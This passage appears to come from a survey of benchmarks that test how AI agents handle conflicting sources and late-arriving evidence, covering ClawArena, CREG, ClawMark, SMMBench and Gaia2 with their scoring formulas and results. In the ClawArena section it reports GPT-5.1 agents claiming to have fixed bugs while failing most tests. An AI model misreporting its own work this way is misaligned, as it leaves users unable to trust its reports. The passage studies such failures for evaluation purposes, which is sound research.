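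Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did each task twice in three arrangements. In one, a single agent did everything. In another, a lead agent could delegate to workers. In the last, the lead agent had to delegate and couldn't read the documents itself. The researchers recorded where both figures were still present.

| Stage | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
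|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead agent | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both figures appeared in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents together read more of the conflicting figures but flagged fewer conflicts. Most of the loss came when workers summarized what they had read, because a worker has no reason to mention a figure that looks normal in one folder. When a single worker read both figures, the team flagged 34% of the conflicts, compared with 23% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, the team flagged 10%, compared with 19% for a single agent.

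The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because requiring delegation also kept the lead agent from reading the documents. Poor communication isn't the only problem, since single agents read both figures in half of the cases but flagged only about a third as many conflicts as they had read. A low score for handling conflicts can mean that an agent never had both claims, had them but missed the contradiction, or noticed it but didn't report it. Recording each stage separates the first cause from the other two.

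### Robot reports with a time, a confidence and an origin

Bezerra and Yamazaki work with robots and sensors, whose reports can carry more information about their origin than a web page usually does. Their benchmark, CREG, which they describe in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), has 350 simulated scenarios. In each, a model judges whether a piece of equipment is normal or faulty. Every report states its source, its confidence, when the event happened and when the report arrived. A program computes the correct probability after each report, and a report's accuracy depends on its stated confidence and its source's reliability:

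accuracy = 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability

A sensor that reports a fault with 90% confidence but has a reliability of 0.5 counts as 70% accurate. The scenarios come in seven groups of 50. In some groups, new evidence should reverse the conclusion, and in others it is too weak to do so. Other groups test late reports about an earlier state, corrections, and sources that differ in reliability.

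The researchers tested four small open models. When the reports were in a standard data format, Qwen2.5 7B was right about the equipment's state at 83% of the steps, Gemma 3 12B at 73%, Qwen2.5 1.5B at 33% and Mistral 7B at 22%. The last two often failed to identify the piece of equipment, so their scores show little about how they weigh evidence. A simple formula that weights reports by source reliability reached 86%.

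Scoring every step revealed errors that a final score would miss. In three other formats, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell to between 20% and 25% after the third report, which often contained the contradictory evidence, then recovered to between 62% and 81% after the fourth. The model also used information about origins poorly. In the scenarios designed to require source reliability, removing information about the reports' origins and reliability raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points, although its probabilities moved slightly further from the correct ones.

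Bezerra and Yamazaki write that two agreeing reports are not necessarily two confirmations, but none of their seven groups tests copied reports separately. They could add a group in which a robot repeats a sensor's reading as its own, and their program could still compute the right probability.

### The six checks applied

| Check | CPB-Static | CPB-Live | Planted legal conflicts | CREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
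| Disagreement | In some episodes | In some episodes | Yes | In many scenarios |
| Judgment | Mostly a fixed two-source rule | Partly | No, flagging is enough | Partly, reliabilities are given |
| Arrival | No | Yes, but no method removes old entries | No | Yes, scored at every step |
| Stability | No | No | No | Yes, in one group |
| Dependence | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | No | Not separately |

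CPB-Live tests independence more directly than any earlier benchmark here, because its designers fixed the origin of every document before the agents began. It would also test whether agents revise their beliefs if they learned about the copying late. In the county-board episode, a fifth agent could discover in round 5 that the register had copied the web page about Petra Kyle. The team should then become less sure of an appointment it had treated as confirmed. If the register had copied only its date format from that page, the team's confidence should stay the same.

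## ClawArena and tests where sources conflict and evidence keeps arriving

The outage example in the first section comes from ClawArena, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues. It combines two problems that most other benchmarks test separately, sources that disagree and new evidence that arrives after the agent has begun to answer. The agent acts as a user's assistant and can read chat histories and a folder of files. It works through a series of rounds, each with one question or task. A program scores its work against a record of events that the agent never sees.

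### From the hidden timeline to the question

Each ClawArena scenario starts from this hidden ground truth, which lists what happened, when, who knew at the time, and where a character's public or private account differs from the facts. In the outage scenario, a startup's data pipeline really was down for 47 minutes, and someone claims the chief technology officer (CTO) approved something.

A second planning document splits each event across several sources, specifying what the official files show, what people write in private and group chats, and what comes out only later. No single source therefore gives the full account. For example, the monitoring log records 47 minutes, while the team's work notes don't mention the CTO's approval. Between 30% and 50% of the messages are irrelevant, and some files look relevant but don't help resolve anything.

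The early rounds present a plausible but incomplete story. Some messages contain planted phrases that sound very confident or wrongly claim a senior person's approval. Later, staged updates add files and messages, including the quality assurance team's assessment and a denial from the CTO. Ji and colleagues distinguish updates to files, which change the factual record, from new messages that change how credible a source looks. The news of the faulty clock in the first section would change a source's apparent credibility.

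The agent also has to learn how the user likes things done. The user first hints at a preference, such as "put that in a table", then corrects an answer that ignores it, and later shows it only through behaviour. The final "silent exam" rounds include no reminders, and only these rounds count towards the score.

The advantage of scoring against a hidden timeline is that no visible source is right by definition. The risk is that an agent can be marked wrong for giving the answer best supported by the evidence it has. If the log's clock is faulty but nobody has found out yet, for example, 47 minutes is the best answer even though it is false. ClawArena's templates address this by requiring a named source in the visible material for every correct option, and at least one round on the limits of what the agent can know. Ji and colleagues judge agents on whether they revise once the contrary evidence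 arrives, "not on whether they were skeptical from the start".

### Three kinds of conflict and one real agreement

Every scenario contains four relations between sources. The last two examples in the table are made up.

| Relation | What the sources do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1, factual conflict | Report different facts | A message gives four minutes, the log 47 |
| C2, authority conflict | Claim an approval that the records don't support | The work notes don't mention the CTO's approval |
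| C3, no conflict | Agree | Two messages and the log name the same failed server |
| C4, conflict over time or process | Disagree about the order of events or whether someone followed a procedure | A manager says the tests came before the release, but the test report has a later date |

Each ClawArena scenario has four slots, and in one of them, C3, the sources agree. This slot is meant to catch agents that see contradictions everywhere, a mistake that MAGIC couldn't detect because all its pairs of passages conflict. In ClawArena's first version, two setups with the same score on one question made opposite mistakes. One missed a real conflict, and the other reported a conflict where the sources agreed. However, because only one slot is C3, an agent that always suspects a conflict is still right about the other three.

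The templates also require each scenario to include at least one update that changes the correct answer to a question the agent has already faced. A table called the reversal matrix lists the earlier and later rounds, what changed, and why the answer should change. This makes ClawArena one of the few benchmarks with realistic office material in which new evidence keeps arriving by design.

Feedback in the input could also help agents revise their answers. It totals about 64,000 tokens, or some 190 per round. If some of it corrects factual mistakes, an agent may change its answer because of the feedback rather than because it has weighed the new evidence.

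### All or nothing

ClawArena has two kinds of rounds. In a multiple-choice round, the agent receives five to ten statements and must select all the true ones and no others. The average round has 6.4 statements, of which 4.5 are true. With six statements there are 63 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 1.6% of the time.

In one experiment in the first version, Ji and colleagues gave partial credit instead. The score was 1 − (*fp* + *fn*)/*n*, where *fp* is the number of wrong statements selected, *fn* the number of correct ones left out, and *n* the total number of statements. Based on the current averages, an agent that always selects every statement would score about 70% under that formula. They mention this weakness, and in the current version they give credit only for selecting the exact set.

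The other rounds are executable checks, in which the agent has to produce or change a file and a short program tests the result. These checks can show when an agent misjudges its own work. In one task from the first version, agents running GPT-5.1 reported that they had fixed the bugs but failed 39 to 47 of 49 tests. The two kinds of rounds measure different abilities. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 once scored 95% on the multiple-choice questions of a hospital scenario and 0% on its executable checks.

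### What streaks have to do with revision

ClawArena ranks agents by a Composite Reliability Score, which depends on the order of right and wrong answers as well as their number. In *N* rounds, let *S* be the number of successes and *k* the number of unbroken runs of successes, and let *S*f and *k*f be the same for failures. Then:

accuracy = *S*/*N*

cohesion = (*S* − *k*)/(*N* − 1)

dispersion = 1 − (*S*f − *k*f)/(*N* − 1)

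reliability = (accuracy + cohesion × dispersion)/2

Cohesion is the share of neighbouring pairs of rounds in which both are right, and dispersion is 1 minus the share in which both are wrong. The first two rows below are examples from Ji and colleagues, and the third reverses the second.

| Results in order | Accuracy | Cohesion | Dispersion | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
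| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

A user may well prefer an assistant that works steadily to one that fails every other time, but the score is a poor measure of revision. If an update arrives after the third round, the agent in the second row is right before it and wrong afterwards, as it would be if it failed to revise. The agent in the third row starts badly and ends well, as it might if an update after the second round had corrected it. Both get the same score, because reversing a sequence changes none of the four numbers. Neighbouring rounds may also concern unrelated matters, so reordering the same questions could change an agent's score.

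### Results from May and June 2026

Ji and colleagues tested 18 models for the May 2026 version. GPT-5.5 had the highest reliability score, 68.28, and GLM-4.7-Flash had the lowest, 38.82. By June, the project's leaderboard also included two Claude models, one of which ranked first. The table shows selected results, in percent except for the last column.

| Model | Harness | All rounds | Multiple choice | Executable checks | Reliability |
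|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (added later) | Claude Code | 79.0 | 71.6 | 82.2 | 70.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 78.3 | 75.8 | 79.3 | 68.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 76.1 | 65.3 | 80.6 | 66.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | OpenClaw | 75.4 | 81.1 | 73.1 | 63.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 70.3 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 63.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (added later) | Claude Code | 72.3 | 58.9 | 77.7 | 61.42 |
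| GLM-4.7-Flash | OpenClaw | 54.1 | 42.1 | 57.0 | 38.82 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than these, so the table is a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

The ranking would look different if it used only the multiple-choice rounds, which most directly test how models handle conflicting sources. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, got 77 of those 95 questions right, and Fable 5 got 68. A nine-question gap is weak evidence for a ranking, but it shows how much the order depends on the executable checks.

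For most of the leading models, the streaks add almost no information beyond accuracy. If a model's right answers fell at random among the rounds, with accuracy *p*, its cohesion would be about *p*² and its dispersion about 1 − (1 − *p*)². For GPT-5.5, these formulas give 61.4% and 95.3%, close to the 61.2% and 95.1% on the leaderboard, so its reliability score is about what you'd expect from its accuracy alone. GPT-5.1 is an exception, but its figures can't all be correct. By the formulas, its listed cohesion and dispersion (59.0% and 95.4%) would require an accuracy of at least 74%, but the leaderboard gives 70.3%.

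### The harness changes the score

Ji and colleagues also found differences of up to 24 points between harnesses. That is nearly as large as the whole range between models, and it complicates the leaderboard, which shows the Claude models in Claude Code and all the others in OpenClaw. (GPT-5.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash both ran in OpenClaw, so the harness doesn't explain the 29 points between them.)

The leaderboard lists Anthropic's models as incompatible with OpenClaw, yet Ji and colleagues ran three of them in OpenClaw for their first version. InternLM's *WildClawBench*, another agent benchmark, also reports OpenClaw results for Claude models. Opus 4.8 scored 64.7%, Opus 4.7 62.2% and Fable 5 62.0%, the reverse of their order on ClawArena. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the harness may not explain the reversal, but readers should be wary of small gaps between models on either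 list.

In the first version, Ji and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on the outage scenario in five harnesses. Overall scores ranged from 51.1% in NanoBot to 60.3% in MetaClaw, which gives some idea of how a harness can matter. NanoBot is a small program that keeps its memory in two text files. MetaClaw runs on top of OpenClaw, collects written procedures from earlier failures, and inserts them into later prompts.

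On one question that required a revision, GPT-5.1 selected the same wrong statements in three harnesses but avoided the mistake in Claude Code. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude Code quoting the source text before reasoning about it. This is only one question, but it fits Reddy and Challaram's finding on MemoryAgentBench that a model did better after listing the relevant facts.

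### The partial refund

According to Ji and colleagues, agents fail to revise mainly when an update requires them to reinterpret what they already know, and the number of updates matters less. Their main example is a scenario about fraud in the online sale of graphics processors, in which an update reports a partial refund of 32,000 yuan. Four models treated it as a full refund.

These models took in the new evidence but concluded too much from it, so they gave up a belief that was still correct, that part of the money was outstanding. An agent that ignored the update could have avoided this error. Two other models lost points in the same scenario because their answers strayed from the required format and the scorer couldn't extract them.

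Another scenario, about research misconduct, tests whether agents give in to authority when they revise. All eight setups that Ji and colleagues examined did not defer to authority and rejected the false statements that someone had endorsed the complaint and recommended a retraction. Most of them still lost the point because they left out a true statement about an ethics board's pre-registration.

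Such cases show where agents went wrong, but they can't establish what makes an update difficult. Testing that would require delivering the same facts in different ways, for example as a plain statement that the seller still owes money and as a receipt from which the agent must work this out. The evidence in the first version was no stronger. Scores on its outage scenario were 28 to 38 points lower in rounds 13–25, after the first update, than in rounds 1–12. Across 12 other scenarios with more varied updates, Claude Haiku's score barely changed. Ji and colleagues concluded that the design of the updates made the difference, but rounds 13–25 also contain different questions, which may have been harder, and the two experiments used different models.

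Ji and colleagues define a measure that would help, the revision rate, which is how often an agent changes its answer after contradictory evidence arrives. They also described a graded score for it that gives 1 point for a revision that cites the new evidence, half a point for mentioning the evidence without clearly changing the answer, and 0 for keeping the old claim. None of their result tables includes a revision rate, and the current scoring rules no longer include the graded score. They could calculate a rate from existing runs, because the reversal matrix already pairs the rounds they would need. The rate should count only the pairs where the agent's first answer was correct. Otherwise a misreading at the start would look like a failure to revise, as with BeliefTrack's failed updates.

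### How much of the benchmark tests revision

Of ClawArena's 337 rounds, 45 bring an update and 24 involve a learned preference. A later round can depend on an earlier update, so 45 isn't an exact count of the questions about revision. The templates guarantee only one overturned answer in each of the 12 scenarios. An agent that failed only those 12 rounds would have an accuracy of 96%.

The 242 executable checks make up 72% of the rounds, and agents failed some of them over formatting. In a scenario about a wrongful dismissal, GPT-5.1 failed two rounds in both harnesses because it left the date off the start of a filename. Those rounds fairly test whether the agent learned a preference, but not how it weighed the evidence for the dismissal. Three tasks about a data breach required timestamps with time zones, particular data types and labels from a fixed list. None of eight setups passed any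 of them, but an agent could fail all three over formatting even if it understood the breach.

One scenario also contains 91.7% of the benchmark's text, about 4.3 million of 4.7 million tokens. It has only 24 rounds, so it doesn't dominate the scores. The other 11 scenarios have 28,000 to 44,000 tokens each, and a current model can read everything in them, so only the large one tests whether an agent can find a contradiction in a big folder.

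The first version of ClawArena, from April 2026, was larger, with 64 scenarios in eight professional fields, 1,879 rounds and 365 updates. Ji and colleagues tested most models on only 12 scenarios, citing cost. Running four models on all 64 would have cost about $10,100, compared with $1,800 for the smaller set. They considered the smaller set representative because GPT-5.2 gave the exact answer in 58.9% of it and 55.4% of the full set.

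The current release has 12 scenarios and 337 rounds, the same totals as the earlier selection, but the contents must have changed. Every scenario now has between 24 and 30 rounds, whereas the first version mentions a 12-round scenario on which every model scored below 30%, and its outage scenario had 66 rounds. When Ji and colleagues compared models on the earlier selection, the overall scores were also much closer to the multiple-choice scores than to the scores on executable checks, which suggests that most of its rounds were multiple-choice. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

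### Changes that nobody announces

In ClawArena's comparison with similar benchmarks, only one other, *ClawMark* (2026), has conflicting sources, updates between turns and a user who returns with new requests. By that comparison, ClawArena adds the unstated preferences and the tests in several harnesses. ClawMark has 100 tasks in 13 professional settings, and each task runs over several simulated working days. The agent has a file system, email, a knowledge base, spreadsheets and a calendar. Some of the evidence comes as images, scanned documents, audio or video, which the agent has to interpret itself.

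Between turns, *ClawMark* changes this environment through "loud events", which are announced, for example by a new email, and "silent mutations", which are unannounced. For example, an agent might check on Monday that a meeting room is free, and overnight someone books it without telling anyone. On Tuesday, the agent will act on an outdated belief unless it checks again. STALE's users at least mention the broken leg, but a silent mutation comes with no message, so the agent has to judge which of its beliefs are likely to be out of date. This is valuable to test, and it mostly involves updating in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, because the calendar was correct when the agent checked it and changed afterward.

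Rule-based programs score the results. Of seven agent systems, the best reached a weighted score of 75.8, which includes partial credit, but none completed more than 20% of the tasks in full. An agent can handle most changes well and still complete few tasks in full. For example, if a task had six checks and an agent had an independent 75.8% chance of passing each, it would pass all six only 19% of the time.

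*ClawMark* also reports that performance drops after the first change from outside, and describes adaptation as a major open problem. This result calls for the same caution as the outage scenario, because later turns may be harder anyway, since they build on earlier work that may already contain mistakes. Running each task without the change as well would show how much of the drop the change causes.

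### Evidence spread over several sources

An agent can resolve a conflict only if it finds both sides. *SMMBench* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,877 questions whose evidence is spread across separate chats, profiles, tables, images and documents. In its introductory example, an agent must combine a department chat, a table of meeting locations and a phone screenshot to work out that John will fly to New York on November 13 for a meeting. Questions require 2.8 sources on average, and in a typical chat the relevant messages are about 45 turns apart.

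One of SMMBench's five tasks is called conflict resolution. Chai and colleagues mention that sources can differ in authority as well as date, but they define the task by date. The agent must find the newer evidence in another source and let it override the old, so the last-write rule applies again. The agent sees everything before it gets the question.

The researchers tested 13 memory and search systems, all using the same Qwen model to write the answers. The best system answered 52% of the conflict questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and 37% for the memory system Mem0. When the researchers supplied the relevant evidence directly, the model scored 84%, with about two thirds of the best system's errors gone. The remaining third came from using the evidence badly. GPT-4.1 analyzed 600 errors across all tasks and also attributed most of them to evidence the system hadn't found.

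Chai and colleagues also tested the same questions with all the evidence moved into one source and the total amount of text unchanged. All three systems they tried did better that way. Spreading the evidence over several sources evidently makes a question harder in itself. This matches the legal review experiment in the previous section, where teams of agents missed conflicts between two figures when different workers had read them.

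Agents can also fail to act correctly even when they have the right facts. In another SMMBench task, the agent has to write an exact tool command, taking every detail from the sources. The best system succeeded in 11% of cases, and the model succeeded in only 28% even when it was given the evidence.

### A clock that keeps running

Gaia2 is Meta's successor to GAIA, but it has little in common with the original's short factual questions. Meta first released it in September 2025 together with *ARE* (2025), a platform for building simulated environments. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 800 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, plus 320 modified versions. Events happen whether or not the agent does anything, and time passes while it thinks.

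In one adaptability scenario, the user plans to view a property with a friend called Kaida. If Kaida replies with another property or time, the agent has to update the calendar event. This meets the arrival condition because the agent has to correct an earlier action when new information makes it wrong, and the correction shows up in what the agent does rather than what it says. But the task requires little judgment, since the user has said in advance how to handle Kaida's reply and nobody disputes which time she prefers.

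A program compares every change the agent makes with a list of required actions. It checks names and numbers exactly and uses a language model to judge free text, such as the wording of a message. It also checks that the actions come in an allowed order and on time. The agent can read any amount without penalty. On 450 runs labeled by people, the program matched their labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging on its own. The program could distinguish a revision from an early lucky guess because it records when the agent changed the calendar.

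Other Gaia2 scenarios contain impossible or contradictory requests, and the agent should ask the user what to do. Few other benchmarks let an agent succeed by declining to choose. Another group repeats existing scenarios with random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam. Because the underlying tasks are the same, comparing scores on the two versions is close to a stability check, but a lower score could reflect the tool failures as well as the irrelevant events.

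GPT-5 with high reasoning effort did best overall, with 42% of scenarios correct on the first attempt, but it failed the time-sensitive ones. Kimi K2, the best open model, reached 21%. An agent that reasons for a long time about whether to change its plan may reach the right conclusion after the deadline. None of the tests with fixed texts can detect this problem. These models are from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

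Froger and colleagues ran all models in the same simple harness. They also tried a version that can use several tools at once, which made the agents more efficient but no more successful, and they concluded that the models limit performance. ClawArena's differences of up to 24 points between harnesses suggest that the harness matters too. Both findings may hold, since Froger and colleagues varied only how the agent calls its tools, while ClawArena's harnesses also differ in how they store and retrieve what the agent has read.

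### The six checks applied

| Check | ClawArena | ClawMark | SMMBench's conflict task | Gaia2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes, with outdated evidence | Only in contradictory requests |
| Judgment | Yes, but not tested against simple rules | Partly | No, the newer evidence wins | Hardly, the request says what to do |
| Arrival | Yes, at least once per scenario | Yes, sometimes unannounced | No | Yes |
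| Stability | Not separately | Not separately | No | Partly, with irrelevant events |
| Dependence | Strong | Strong | Mostly | Strong |
| Independence | No | No | No | No |

ClawArena is one of very few benchmarks that meet the first three conditions together with realistic material. In one of its questions, agents have to rank sources by reliability, and only three of the eight setups examined got the ranking fully right. Revision can't be scored as exactly in ClawArena as in BeliefTrack, but ClawArena's agents have to decide for themselves what counts as evidence.

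It is harder to say how much judgment this takes. The templates call for a misleading account in early rounds, then contradictions and authoritative confirmation in later ones. In the outage scenario, the accurate source is a log and the mistaken one is a private message. An agent that always preferred official files to messages, and newer files to older ones, might do well without assessing anything. Ji and colleagues don't report how such an agent would score. They also tell their scenario writers to give every scenario a file of working principles that advises the agent to attribute claims cautiously and put evidence first.

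The templates also require at least two independent sources for every key judgment. This protects the answer keys, but it also means that the true claim always has multiple sources. If no false claim has more, an agent can succeed by counting sources, without checking whether some of them copied from others.
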